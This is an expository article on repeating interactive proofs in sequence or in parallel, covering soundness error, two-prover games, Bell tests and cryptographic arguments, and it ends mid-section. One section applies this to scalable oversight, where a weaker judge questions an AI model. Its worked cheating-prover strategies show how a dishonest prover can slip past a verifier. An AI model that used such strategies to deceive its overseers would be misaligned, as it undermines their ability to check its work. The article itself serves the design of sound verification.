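# Parallel versus sequential repetition and the cost of interaction rounds

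## Provers, verifiers, soundness error and rounds

In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a prover's claim by asking the prover random questions. Computer scientists have studied such proofs since the 1980s, mainly as a way for a weak computer to check the work of a strong one. A dishonest prover can pass a single test by luck, so the verifier usually repeats the test, either one run after another or many at once. This choice affects how long the check takes and, in some cases, whether it works.

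*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives an everyday example. Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. To test her, Arthur tosses a coin while her back is turned, uses the result to decide which drink goes in which of two unmarked cups, and asks her which is which. If Marla cannot taste the difference, she still guesses right half the time, so one trial catches a false claim with probability 1/2. Her chance of guessing right in all of fifty trials is less than 1 in 10^15.

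Arthur could pour one pair of cups, wait for Marla's answer and then pour the next. He could also set out all fifty pairs at the start and collect the answers together, which is much quicker. It isn't obvious that the quicker test is as good, because Marla has every pair in front of her before she answers.

### What the verifier is promised

Marla is the *prover*, who answers questions and may lie. Arthur is the *verifier*, who asks the questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The theory usually allows the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier only a modest amount. A *round* is one message from the verifier and the prover's reply. A *run* is one complete execution of the protocol, and the *transcript* is the record of all the messages in it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) count rounds this way in *How to Avoid Debate*. Arora and Barak count each message separately, so a protocol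 with two rounds in their book has one round here.

A useful protocol needs two properties. *Completeness* is about true claims: an honest prover that follows the protocol should get them accepted. When that happens with certainty, completeness is perfect. Soundness is about false claims, and its measure is the *soundness error* v, the highest probability with which any cheating strategy gets a false claim accepted. In symbols,

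Pr[verifier accepts x] ≤ v, for every false claim x and every prover strategy.

The probability here comes from the verifier's coin tosses. The bound has to hold against the best possible liar, so the probability doesn't measure how often provers lie or how skilful a typical liar is.

The taste test has an exact mathematical counterpart. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. A prover claims that G₁ and G₂ are *not* isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its numbering and asks which graph it started from. A powerful prover can always answer correctly if the claim is true, but if it is false, a shuffled copy of G₁ looks exactly like a shuffled copy of G₂ and the prover can only guess. This one-round protocol therefore has perfect completeness and v = 1/2.

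Arora and Barak show that a verifier that tosses no coins gains nothing from interaction, because the prover can predict every question and send the finished transcript as a written proof. Requiring zero soundness error has the same effect, since the verifier can then check only claims that have a short written proof. To check more than that, the verifier must accept some chance of error, which it can make small by repetition.

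### Why two provers are easier to check than one

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) added a second prover. The provers can agree on any plan beforehand, but once the questions start, they cannot exchange messages or see each other's questions. The paper compares them to suspects who rehearse a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms. It also describes a bank customer with two cards, which the machine keeps from communicating once they are inside. Even if both provers are dishonest, the second one helps the verifier, which can check one prover's answers against the other's.

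A small example shows how much separating the provers can help the verifier. The false claim is that someone can colour a triangle's three corners red and blue so that no two corners match. If the verifier asks a single prover for the colours of two different corners, the prover answers "red" and "blue" and passes every time. With two separated provers, the verifier independently picks a random corner for each, giving nine equally likely pairs of questions. It expects the same colour when the corners coincide and different colours when they differ. The provers now need a plan covering all three corners. A shared plan must give at least two corners the same colour, so it fails on at least two of the nine pairs, and the provers' best chance of winning is 7/9. Following different plans doesn't help, because whichever of the eight possible colourings the second prover uses, the first can give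 acceptable answers on at most seven of the nine pairs.

The test needs the questions in which both provers get the same corner. Without them, one prover could always say "red" and the other always "blue", and they would win every time. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız describe the same failure in a test for colouring graphs with three colours in *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs*.

The triangle test is a *two-prover game*: a one-round protocol in which two provers who cannot communicate each get a question and the verifier judges the pair of answers. The *value* of a game is the highest probability with which the provers can win it. Oliva Valls (2007), in *Parallel Repetition Theorem and Unique Games*, writes this as

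ω(G) = max over P₁, P₂ of Pr[V(x, y, P₁(x), P₂(y)) = 1].

Here x and y are the two questions, which the verifier draws together from a fixed distribution. P₁ and P₂ are the provers' plans, and V equals 1 when the verifier accepts. Because the provers are separated, P₁ depends only on x and P₂ only on y. When the provers' claim is false, the value of the game is the soundness error of the check. Shared randomness would not raise this value, because a random plan is an average over fixed plans, and some fixed plan does at least as well as the average. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can establish any claim that a larger number can.

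### Two orders of repetition

In *sequential repetition*, each run starts only after the previous one has ended. In *parallel repetition*, all runs proceed together, and each run is called a *copy*. The timeline below compares them for a two-round protocol run three times.

| Round | Sequential repetition | Parallel repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1: first question, reply | First questions of copies 1, 2 and 3, then three replies |
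| 2 | Run 1: second question, reply; run 1 ends | Second questions of copies 1, 2 and 3, then three replies; all copies end |
| 3 | Run 2: first question, reply | |
| 4 | Run 2: second question, reply; run 2 ends | |
| 5 | Run 3: first question, reply | |
| 6 | Run 3: second question, reply; run 3 ends | |

With two provers, the verifier replaces each message to a single prover with two messages in the same round, one to each prover. In parallel repetition of a two-prover game, the first prover receives the list x₁, …, xₙ, the second receives y₁, …, yₙ, and each returns n answers.

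If one run takes r rounds, n runs take nr rounds in sequence and r rounds in parallel. Parallel repetition saves only rounds. As Chiesa and colleagues set out, running n copies in parallel multiplies the length of the prover's messages, the length of the verifier's messages and the number of coin tosses by n, just as running them in sequence does.

The orders also differ in which questions a prover has seen when it answers. In sequence, the answer in run i can depend on the questions of runs 1 to i, while in parallel it can depend on the questions of all n copies. Two provers can therefore link their answers across parallel copies, so their probability of winning all n is not necessarily at most vⁿ, even if they win each copy with probability at most v and the verifier draws the questions independently. The argument for the vⁿ bound, which Minzer (2022) goes through in *Topics in Theoretical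 Computer Science*, requires each answer to depend only on its own copy's question.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose for the moment that the runs really are independent, and that the verifier accepts only if every run ends in acceptance. A false claim then survives n runs with probability at most vⁿ. To bring this down to a target d, the verifier needs vⁿ ≤ d. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln v is negative, gives

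n ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/v).

A common target is d = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) judge these 40 bits of security to be enough against a live verifier, because the prover gets only one attempt per execution and the verifier sees it fail. In many cryptographic systems, the prover works alone and can retry offline until it gets challenges that suit it, so the system they compare with their own aims for 128 bits.

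The table applies the formula to that target, rounding up to whole runs. The last two columns suppose that one run takes five rounds.

| Error v per run | Runs needed for 2⁻⁴⁰ | Rounds in sequence | Rounds in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 26 | 130 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| 7/9 (the triangle game) | 111 | 555 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 264 | 1,320 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2,759 | 13,795 | 5 |

The parallel column is the ideal case, in which n copies do as much as n independent runs.

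The number of runs depends far more on how likely a single run is to catch a cheat than on the target d. When that probability is a small ε, ln(1/v) is close to ε and the verifier needs about 27.7/ε runs, so a check that is ten times weaker needs about ten times as many. Tightening the target adds comparatively few runs. Halving d adds one run at v = 0.5, about seven at v = 0.9 and about 69 at v = 0.99.

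A verifier can also reduce the soundness error within a single run. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which applies these definitions to language-model agents, includes a protocol of up to 400 rounds and proves soundness errors below 2⁻²³ for a whole tier of its tasks. A 400-round check with that error needs only two runs to bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰, but the second run adds 400 rounds if the verifier runs them sequentially.

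All of this relies on perfect completeness. If an honest prover fails one run in a hundred, a verifier that requires all 264 runs to succeed will accept a true claim with probability 0.99²⁶⁴, or about 7%. The verifier can instead accept when enough runs succeed. Arora and Barak use a majority vote for protocols in which honest provers succeed at least two thirds of the time and cheating provers at most one third. This method requires a gap between the two success rates, and more runs than the simple formula gives.

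### The same problem in AI oversight

Researchers call the task of checking a model more capable than its judge *scalable oversight*. The prover is the model, and the verifier is a human or a trusted weaker model. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study the version in which neural networks play both parts. Chen and colleagues use the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Only human judgement can settle whether each passage is right, and having a person read the whole contract to produce one training label would cost too much. So the judge questions the model and checks a few of its answers, as Arthur does with the cups. (Proposals for debate between AI models add an opponent who helps the judge find the flaw.)

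Each exchange takes time, because the model has to write a reply and the judge has to read it. The verifier therefore has a *round budget*, the largest number of rounds it can complete. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one language model cross-examine another, cites a formal account of human verifiers in which the person must confirm good answers and spot bad ones within a finite "fatigue limit". If that limit were 100 rounds, repeating a one-round check with v = 0.9 in sequence could reduce the soundness error to about 1 in 38,000. The trillion-to-one target requires 264 runs.

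The formula is weaker in this setting because v is hard to know. It accounts for unlucky choices of questions, but a judge can also make the same mistake every time. *Trust but Verify* warns that a language model acting as verifier may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the edge of its competence. If the model would miss a flaw whatever it asked, then v = 1 for that claim and more runs will not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) responds to this kind of worry by dropping earlier work's assumptions that the human checks perfectly and that the rounds are independent.

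Recent protocols for AI oversight have used both parallel and sequential repetition. Chen and colleagues repeat a single-prover protocol σ times in parallel, which lowers its error to 2^−σ without adding rounds. Guan and colleagues start with a protocol whose error is 1/3 and repeat it 26 times in sequence to reach an error of 2^−40. They restore the model to its initial state before each run, so it keeps no trace of earlier runs, but the number of rounds grows 26-fold.

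## Why the error multiplies when runs follow one another

Suppose a prover with a false claim faces n runs in sequence, and the verifier accepts only if the prover passes all of them. Let Wᵢ be the event that it passes run i. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr[it passes every run] = Pr[W₁] × Pr[W₂ | W₁] × … × Pr[Wₙ | W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁].

This holds for any events, dependent or not. The bound vⁿ follows if no factor exceeds v.

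Take run i and fix everything that happened before it: the questions, the answers, the verdicts and any coins the prover tossed. Call this history h. The verifier now tosses new coins, so each possible question is as likely as it was in the very first run. The prover may use h to choose its answers, but with h fixed, "answer as you would after h" is just one strategy for a single run. No strategy passes a single run with probability above v, so

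Pr[Wᵢ | h] ≤ v, for every history h.

The i-th factor is the prover's chance of passing run i, averaged over the histories in which it passed runs 1 to i − 1, so it is also at most v. The product of the n factors is therefore at most vⁿ.

With two provers, the proof must also check that, once h is fixed, the first prover's answer depends only on its own question xᵢ and the second's only on yᵢ. The game's value v is defined over plans of this kind, so the provers win run i with probability at most v, even if both know all of h. In the triangle game, where they pretend to have coloured three corners with two colours, they can meet after each run, discuss the verdict and agree on new colours, but any plan they agree on still fails on at least two of the nine question pairs. They therefore win all ten of ten runs with probability at most (7/9)¹⁰, about 8%.

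This argument does not require the runs to be independent. A prover might answer carelessly after three passes in a row, which would make later results depend on earlier ones. But however it uses its memory, its chance of passing the next run is at most v. It can pass all n runs with probability exactly vⁿ by ignoring earlier runs and playing its best single-run strategy each time.

The order matters because the verifier draws the questions for run i after h is complete, so h carries no information about them. In parallel, an answer in copy 1 can depend on the question in copy 2, so winning copy 1 can make some questions in copy 2 more likely than others, and the bound on the second factor no longer follows. (A single prover with unlimited computing power still cannot beat vⁿ in parallel, but that takes a different proof.)

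### Provers with a memory

Physicists needed the same result for Bell tests, which are two-prover games with particles as the provers. The usual game is CHSH, named after the initials of its four inventors. Each prover receives a random bit and returns a bit. They win if their answers agree, unless both received 1, in which case their answers must differ. Always answering 0 wins three times out of four and no classical plan does better, so the value is 3/4. Quantum theory predicts that entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. A win rate well above 3/4 is therefore evidence against any classical account of the particles.

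The standard analysis treated the trials as independent. Barrett, Collins and colleagues (2002), in *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole*, dropped that assumption and let each particle's response depend on all earlier measurements and results on both sides. They found that the chance of winning the next trial is still at most 3/4, by the argument above. They also showed that this argument fails when all the measurements happen at once. Classical provers can win both of two simultaneous copies with probability 10/16, but at most 9/16 in sequence.

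A similar bound holds when the verifier counts wins instead of demanding a perfect record. For any game that provers either win or lose, Elkouss and Wehner (2015), in *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities*, proved that

Pr[at least c wins in n runs] ≤ Σ (from i = c to n) C(n, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The right-hand side is the chance that a coin with probability v of heads shows at least c heads in n tosses, and setting c = n gives vⁿ again. For a Bell test in Delft with 196 wins in 245 trials, the bound gives about 0.039. A second test, *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), had 237 wins in 300 trials. The analysis that allows for memory gives 0.061, against 0.029 for a conventional one that assumes independent trials, Gaussian statistics and perfect random numbers. Memory cannot account for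 the difference, because provers without memory already reach Elkouss and Wehner's bound.

Memory can help the provers when the verifier does not simply count wins. Experimenters often calculate a separate success rate for each of the four question pairs and add the four rates. Barrett and colleagues showed that provers can exploit this by arranging to lose on whichever pair has come up most often, because one more loss lowers that pair's rate least. Their expected score then rises slightly above the classical limit, although the excess shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. This strategy does not help them when the verifier only counts wins.

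### What breaks the bound

The proof relies on the verifier choosing fresh questions for each run. If the verifier asks the same questions in every run, provers who pass the first run can repeat their answers, and the error stays at v however many runs follow.

Milder restrictions on the second run's questions also raise the provers' chance of passing. Suppose the verifier in the triangle game never asks the same pair of corners twice. If the first run used corner 1 for one prover and corner 3 for the other, the provers can switch to a colouring in which corners 1 and 3 match. One of that colouring's two losing pairs has already been asked, so they pass the second run with probability 7/8 instead of 7/9. If the first run used the same corner for both provers, they can pass the second with probability 6/8. Altogether they can pass both runs with probability 46/72, or 0.64, compared with 49/81,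 or 0.60, if the verifier chooses the second pair independently of the first.

Predictable questions cause the same problem. The 1982 Bell test by Aspect, Dalibard and Roger switched its measurement settings every 10 nanoseconds in a periodic pattern, so a classical system that remembered the earlier settings could have worked out the current setting at the far end (Larsson 2014, *Loopholes in Bell Inequality Tests of Local Realism*). In 1998, Weihs and colleagues removed this problem by using a physical random number generator to choose each setting.

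A small bias is much less serious, provided the verifier allows for it. If the probability of each question bit in the CHSH game differs from 1/2 by at most τ, the provers can choose to lose only on the least likely question pair. Elkouss and Wehner calculate that this raises the value of the game to 3/4 + τ − τ². With τ = 0.01 the value is 0.7599, and the bound on the probability of passing 100 runs in a row becomes about 3.7 times larger, roughly what it would be for 95 unbiased runs.

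Two provers must also be unable to communicate during a run. If the first can tell the second which corner it received, they can win the triangle game every time. The first always says "red", and the second says "red" if the corners are the same and "blue" if they differ.

In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) used the speed of light to prevent two provers from communicating during an exchange. The provers claimed to know a three-colouring of a graph with 1,097 edges. The verifier had two stations 60 metres apart, each next to one prover. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel that far, and each exchange took at most 192 nanoseconds. About half a million runs, which took roughly one second in total, reduced the soundness error to e⁻¹⁰⁰. A new run began about every two microseconds, so the provers had time to send each other messages between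 runs, and the bound on the soundness error allows for this.

Their bound on v covers only classical provers. With entangled provers the errors still multiply, but it is difficult to prove that v is far enough below 1. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) gives a three-prover version whose analysis requires a number of sequential runs that grows as the fourth power of the number of lines. For the graph in the experiment, Alikhani and colleagues estimate that this means 2 × 10¹⁸ runs, which would take millennia. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) gives a newer protocol and a proof of its soundness against entangled provers, with a number of runs that grows only in proportion to the number of lines.

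### Provers with limited computing power

Many cryptographic protocols are sound only against provers that cannot solve some hard problem in the time available. Cryptographers call these *arguments*, and reserve *proofs* for protocols that are sound against any prover. The proof of the vⁿ bound has a gap for arguments, because a history h may include something the prover found by luck, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. A limited prover starting from scratch could not then carry out the strategy "answer as you would after h", so the single-run bound may not apply to that strategy.

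Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997), in *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, worked out what survives. They picture the possible histories as a tree, with branches that end wherever the verifier rejects. If a prover passes m runs with probability above vᵐ, the tree must contain some history after which it passes the next run with probability above v. What this implies depends on how one models a limited prover:

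- A *non-uniform* prover gets a short piece of free advice for each length of input. The advice can be the prover's state after the favourable history, which gives a limited prover that beats v in a single run. That is a contradiction, so the bound vᵐ holds exactly.
- A *uniform* prover gets no advice and must find a favourable history by simulating runs and searching. This works only if such histories are common enough. The theorem is correspondingly weaker: with as many runs as the input has bits, the error becomes *negligible*, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the input length.

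In practice, protocols often rest every run on one instance of a hard problem, such as a particular hash function. A prover that solves this instance can cheat in all the runs, so extra runs cannot reduce the error below the probability that the prover solves it. Damgård and Pfitzmann therefore prove a guarantee that relates a prover's success to the time needed to break the hash function. In their protocol, which has an error of 3/4 per run, a prover that takes time T and passes all m runs with probability p above (3/4)ᵐ can be used to break the hash function in time of about 10T / (p − (3/4)ᵐ). They aim for an error of 2⁻⁵⁰, which takes 121 runs by the formula in the previous section. The designer can then choose a hash function that would take an attacker too long to break.

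Sequential repetition is still safer than parallel repetition for arguments. Chung and Pass (2015), in *Tight Parallel Repetition Theorems for Public-Coin Arguments Using KL-Divergence*, say that it reduces error at an essentially optimal rate, whereas parallel repetition fails completely for some arguments. Haitner, in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, says slightly more cautiously that sequential repetition works in most computational models.

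*Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions* (Morimae and Yamakawa, 2023) studies protocols that test whether a prover has a quantum computer, where the verifier may need unlimited computing time to reach its verdict after the conversation ends. Nobody knows whether sequential repetition reduces the error of such protocols in general. Morimae and Yamakawa imagine a cheating prover that always passes with 99% of its possible random strings and always fails with the rest, so its error in one run is 0.99. If it reuses the same string in every run, it passes all of them with probability 0.99, however many there are. With an efficient verifier, the prover could simulate the verifier to test its string beforehand, which would raise its single-run error close to 1. Here it cannot compute the verdict, so its single-run error can stay at 0.99 even though repetition doesn't lower it. Morimae and Yamakawa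 therefore require the single-run bound to hold separately for almost every random string, and prove that sequential repetition then reduces the error.

### Stopping at the first failure

A verifier that requires a perfect record can stop as soon as the prover fails a run. This leaves the soundness error unchanged, because the later runs could not have rescued the claim. It does make cheats cheap to deal with. If a cheat passes each run with probability v, run i takes place with probability vⁱ⁻¹, so the average number of runs is

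1 + v + v² + … + vⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − vⁿ) / (1 − v).

No cheating prover can last longer than this on average, because none reaches run i with probability above vⁱ⁻¹. An honest prover must still complete all n runs. The table compares the two provers for a target error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

| Error v per run | Runs for an honest prover | Average runs for a cheat, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| 7/9 (the triangle game) | 111 | 4.5 |
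| 0.9 | 264 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2,759 | 100 |

The verifier saves more runs when more of the claims are false. With v = 0.9 and one false claim in ten, the average is still about 239 runs per claim. If half are false, the average falls to 137.

A verifier that counts wins needs a stricter stopping rule. Elkouss and Wehner assume that the number of trials does not depend on the results, and warn against running a few more because the evidence is not yet strong enough. A verifier may reject early once the required number of wins is out of reach, but it may not keep going until the count is high enough. Allowing restarts also increases the chance of error. A prover that may restart the whole check after each rejection, up to k attempts in all, can get a false claim accepted with probability up to k times vⁿ.

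### Choosing later questions in the light of earlier answers

The proof does not require the runs to be identical. The verifier can use h to choose the next check. If every check it might choose has error at most v, whatever h contains, the bound is still vⁿ. If the checks differ in strength, the bound is the product of their errors. Elkouss and Wehner apply this to Bell experiments in which a signal determines which game the experimenters score in each trial. They also suggest using data from earlier runs to find a better test for later ones.

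Choosing later questions based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a general question about a long contract exposes a false claim with probability 1/10. The answer also names the clause on which the claim depends, and a question about that clause exposes the false claim with probability 1/2. One general run followed by 40 focused ones brings the error below 2⁻⁴⁰. General questions alone would take 264 runs to do the same. A verifier working in parallel has to send the first question of every copy before it receives an answer naming the clause.

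The focused check has to be that strong for every clause the prover might name, because a cheating prover will name the clause with the weakest check. The verifier also needs new random coins to choose its question, because the prover has seen the same answers and can predict any question that follows from them by a fixed rule.

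## One prover answering many copies at once

The proof for sequential repetition does not cover parallel copies, but a single prover with unlimited computing power still gains nothing from seeing all the questions at once. Its best chance of getting a false claim through all n copies is exactly vⁿ, where v is its best chance with one copy.

As in sequential repetition, the prover can succeed with probability vⁿ by playing each copy separately. It is harder to show that no joint strategy does better. Goldreich (2025) sets out the proof in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* and warns against taking the result for granted, because the same statement is false for several provers and for provers with limited computing power.

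### The game tree

Goldreich draws the protocol as a tree of all the conversations that could take place. Each point in the tree has a value, which is the highest probability of acceptance that a prover can achieve from there on. The calculation starts at the ends of the tree and works back:

- At the end of a conversation, the value is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average of the values that can follow, weighted by how likely the verifier is to send each message.
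- Where the prover speaks next, the value is the largest of the values that can follow.

The value at the start of the tree is v. If the verifier keeps some coin tosses secret, as in the graph test, the tree includes them as one last message from the verifier, after the prover's final reply.

Suppose the verifier tosses a coin to choose between questions A and B. The prover gives reply 1 or reply 2, and the verifier then makes a random spot check. A false claim passes this check with the following probabilities.

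| Question | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The prover should give reply 1 to A and reply 2 to B, so these two points have values 3/4 and 1/2. Their average, 5/8, is the soundness error of one run.

With two copies and questions A and B, the prover can choose among four pairs of replies, which pass both spot checks with probabilities 3/16, 3/8, 1/16 and 1/8. The highest, 3/8, is the product of the best probabilities for the two questions separately, 3/4 and 1/2. The same holds for the other question pairs.

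| Questions in copies 1 and 2 | Best chance of passing both |
|---|---|
| A, A | 9/16 |
| A, B | 3/8 |
| B, A | 3/8 |
| B, B | 1/4 |

The four pairs are equally likely, so the value for two copies is their average, 25/64. This is (5/8)².

The general proof shows that every point in the tree for n copies has a value equal to the product of the n corresponding values in the single-run tree. At the ends this is clear, because a product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every copy accepts. Where the prover speaks, it picks the pair of replies with the largest product. Probabilities are never negative, so

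max over i, j of (aᵢ × bⱼ) = (max over i of aᵢ) × (max over j of bⱼ).

When the verifier speaks, its copies use independent coins, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The coins stay independent throughout the conversation because the verifier's messages in each copy depend only on that copy's coins and earlier messages. Working back to the start gives vⁿ.

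The proof also works when the copies check different claims, and the chance that all of them pass is then the product of the separate errors. The proof does not apply to two separated provers, because each sees only its own question. Each prover must give the same answer at every point of the tree that looks the same to it, so the provers cannot always pick the best continuation.

When n copies run in parallel, a single prover's best chance of passing all of them is exactly its best single-run chance to the power n, even if it sends quantum messages and entangles its answers across copies. *Parallel repetition with a threshold in quantum interactive proofs* (2020) starts from this known result.

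### When honest provers sometimes fail

A majority vote, which protects honest provers that fail now and then, also works in parallel if v is below 1/2 and honest provers succeed more than half the time. Let g be the gap between 1/2 and v. Goldreich proves that a false claim then survives n copies with probability at most

exp(−2g²n).

With v = 1/3, the gap is 1/6, and the verifier needs 500 copies to reach an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The number of copies needed grows quickly as v approaches 1/2.

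| Error v per copy | Copies if all must accept | Copies under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20 | 222 |
| 1/3 | 26 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 1,387 |
| 0.45 | 35 | 5,546 |

Goldreich derives this bound from the case where all copies must accept. For any set of k copies, the prover passes all k with probability at most vᵏ, however it links its answers. The game-tree proof still applies when there are other copies, because the prover could simulate them itself.

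A majority can accept only if some set of n/2 copies all accept. Each such set does so with probability at most v^(n/2), so the probability that a majority accepts is at most C(n, n/2) × v^(n/2), which is less than (2√v)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows only if v is below 1/4. For v = 1/3, Goldreich notes that the verifier could require 66% of the copies to accept instead of a simple majority. But an honest prover that succeeds two thirds of the time would exceed that threshold by less than one percentage point on average, so the standard bound guarantees a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ only with about 312,000 copies.

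He therefore uses a theorem that Panconesi and Srinivasan published in 1997. The usual proof that independent coins rarely stray far from their average (the Chernoff bound) needs less than full independence. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i accepts and 0 otherwise, and let t be a positive number. Then e^(tXᵢ) equals 1 + (eᵗ − 1)Xᵢ, and multiplying these out over all the copies gives

E[e^(t(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = Σ over sets I of (eᵗ − 1)^|I| × Pr[every copy in I accepts].

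Every term on the right is positive, and each probability is at most v^|I|, so the sum is no larger than it would be for n independent coins with probability v of heads. The rest of the Chernoff proof uses only this sum, so the same bound holds for linked copies.

Goldreich conjectures that a prover facing the majority rule still does best by playing each copy separately, though his proof does not need this. A small extension of the game-tree argument proves the conjecture for classical provers. Let F be the chance that a majority of n independent copies succeed, where copy i succeeds with chance pᵢ. Raising any pᵢ never lowers F, so the prover should maximise each copy's chance separately. F is linear in each pᵢ, so averaging F over the verifier's independent messages gives the same result as averaging each copy's chance first and then computing F. The induction then runs as before, with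 F in place of the product. The exact error is therefore the coin-tossing probability that Elkouss and Wehner proved as a bound for sequential runs, with a majority as the required number of wins. For v = 1/3, about 420 copies bring the error down to 2⁻⁴⁰, so the bound of 500 is fairly close. Molina's *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2011) considers the same question for quantum provers and gives upper bounds.

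The verifier can set the acceptance threshold above one half. In the earlier example with v = 0.9 and honest provers that fail one run in a hundred, a majority vote would not help, since cheating provers can also pass most copies. If the verifier instead runs 1,100 copies and requires 1,056 acceptances (96%), the Chernoff bound shows that the probabilities of accepting a cheating prover and of rejecting an honest one are both below 2⁻⁴⁰.

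### How one copy can help in another

Until the late 1990s, researchers seem to have assumed that parallel repetition also reduced the error of arguments, the protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 1997, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* that it can fail to reduce the error at all. For any n, they built a four-message protocol whose error is 1/2 whether the verifier runs one copy or n copies in parallel.

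Haitner (2009) explained the idea in a talk with locked safes. The version for two copies works like this:

1. The verifier picks a random bit and sends it in a locked safe.
2. The prover sends back a locked safe of its own.
3. The verifier opens its safe.
4. The prover opens its safe. The verifier accepts if the two bits match and the prover's safe is not simply the verifier's own safe returned.

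An honest prover has a key to the verifier's safe, so it can read the bit inside and lock the same bit in its own safe. A cheating prover has no key and must lock up its bit before the verifier's safe is opened, so it must guess and passes half the time.

With two copies in parallel, the cheat receives two safes. Without knowing what is in either, it sends the safe from copy 2 as its reply in copy 1, and the safe from copy 1 as its reply in copy 2. The verifier then opens both safes, which shows the cheat how to open them as its own in the last step. The verifier accepts both copies if the two bits are equal, which has probability 1/2. If the copies were independent, the probability would be 1/4.

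For n copies, the prover must send n − 1 safes in each copy, and the verifier checks whether the sum of their bits and its own bit are both odd or both even. The cheat fills each copy with the safes from all the others. Every copy then accepts if the total of all n bits is even and rejects if it is odd. The cheat still passes only half the copies on average, but because it passes all or none, it succeeds on 40 copies with probability 1/2 instead of about one in a trillion.

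The trick fails when the runs happen in sequence, because the cheating prover must hand over its safe in run 1 before the verifier has locked the safe for run 2.

In the real protocol, the safes are encrypted messages, and the encryption must prevent anyone from turning one ciphertext into another with related contents. The game-tree proof gives no useful bound here, because a prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and pass every time. The value of the tree is therefore 1, and the theorem bounds the error of n copies only by 1ⁿ, which is still 1. An AI model always has limited computing power, but that alone does not make batching unsafe. If the bound v holds for one copy against every possible prover, including those with unlimited computing power, then the bound vⁿ holds for n copies against the model too.

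Each protocol of this kind is built to defeat parallel repetition for a chosen number of copies. If a verifier ran 40 copies of the two-copy version, a cheating prover could pair them up and pass with probability 2⁻²⁰, which is far higher than 2⁻⁴⁰ but still small. But Pietrzak and Wikström later built a single eight-message protocol whose error stays above a fixed constant for any feasible number of copies. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

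### Which protocols are safe as they are

The cheating prover in this example uses the verifier's messages from one copy to construct its own messages in another. This helps because the prover could not have generated the verifier's messages itself. In a *public-coin* protocol, the verifier's messages are only fresh random coin tosses. A prover can toss coins itself, so seeing the tosses from another copy doesn't help it.

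To turn this into a proof, suppose some limited prover passes n copies too often. We can use it to build a cheater for a single run. The cheater puts the real verifier in a randomly chosen copy and simulates the verifiers in the others. After each round, it tries many possible continuations to see whether the prover is still likely to pass. If so, it forwards the prover's answer to the real verifier. Otherwise, it rewinds the prover and draws new messages for the simulated verifiers. The cheater succeeds with probability above v, which is a contradiction. It has to guess what the real verifier might send next, which is easy with public coins.

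Two large classes of argument therefore need no repair:

- **Public-coin protocols**, with any feasible number of rounds. Chung and Liu proved in 2010 that their error falls at the ideal rate, vⁿ.
- **Three-message protocols**, even if the verifier has secrets. The verifier sends only one message per copy, so it never opens in a later message what it locked in an earlier one. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner proved the ideal rate for these in 2005.

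As in sequence, the error cannot fall below the chance that the prover breaks the cryptography.

The proof is harder for a quantum prover because measuring its answer can destroy its state, and an unknown quantum state can't be copied beforehand. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, repair the state after each attempt. The repaired prover is about as likely to pass as before, but it might remember the real verifier's question and deliberately fail on it. To prevent this, they ask it more dummy questions than its memory can hold. They prove that the error still falls exponentially for both classes. For public-coin protocols with m messages, the proven rate is slower, with an exponent proportional to n/m² instead of n. It is still unknown whether the error really falls more slowly or the proof only gives a weaker bound.

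### Stopping at random

For other arguments, the verifier has to change the protocol before running it in parallel. Haitner found a simple change. At the start of each round of an r-round protocol, the verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2r), and otherwise continues as usual.

Accepting for no reason makes the check weaker in a single run, so it seems an odd way to improve one. The verifier reaches the end at least half the time, so the error rises from v to at most (1 + v)/2. A protocol with error 1/2 may now have error 3/4. The extra stops can only help honest provers.

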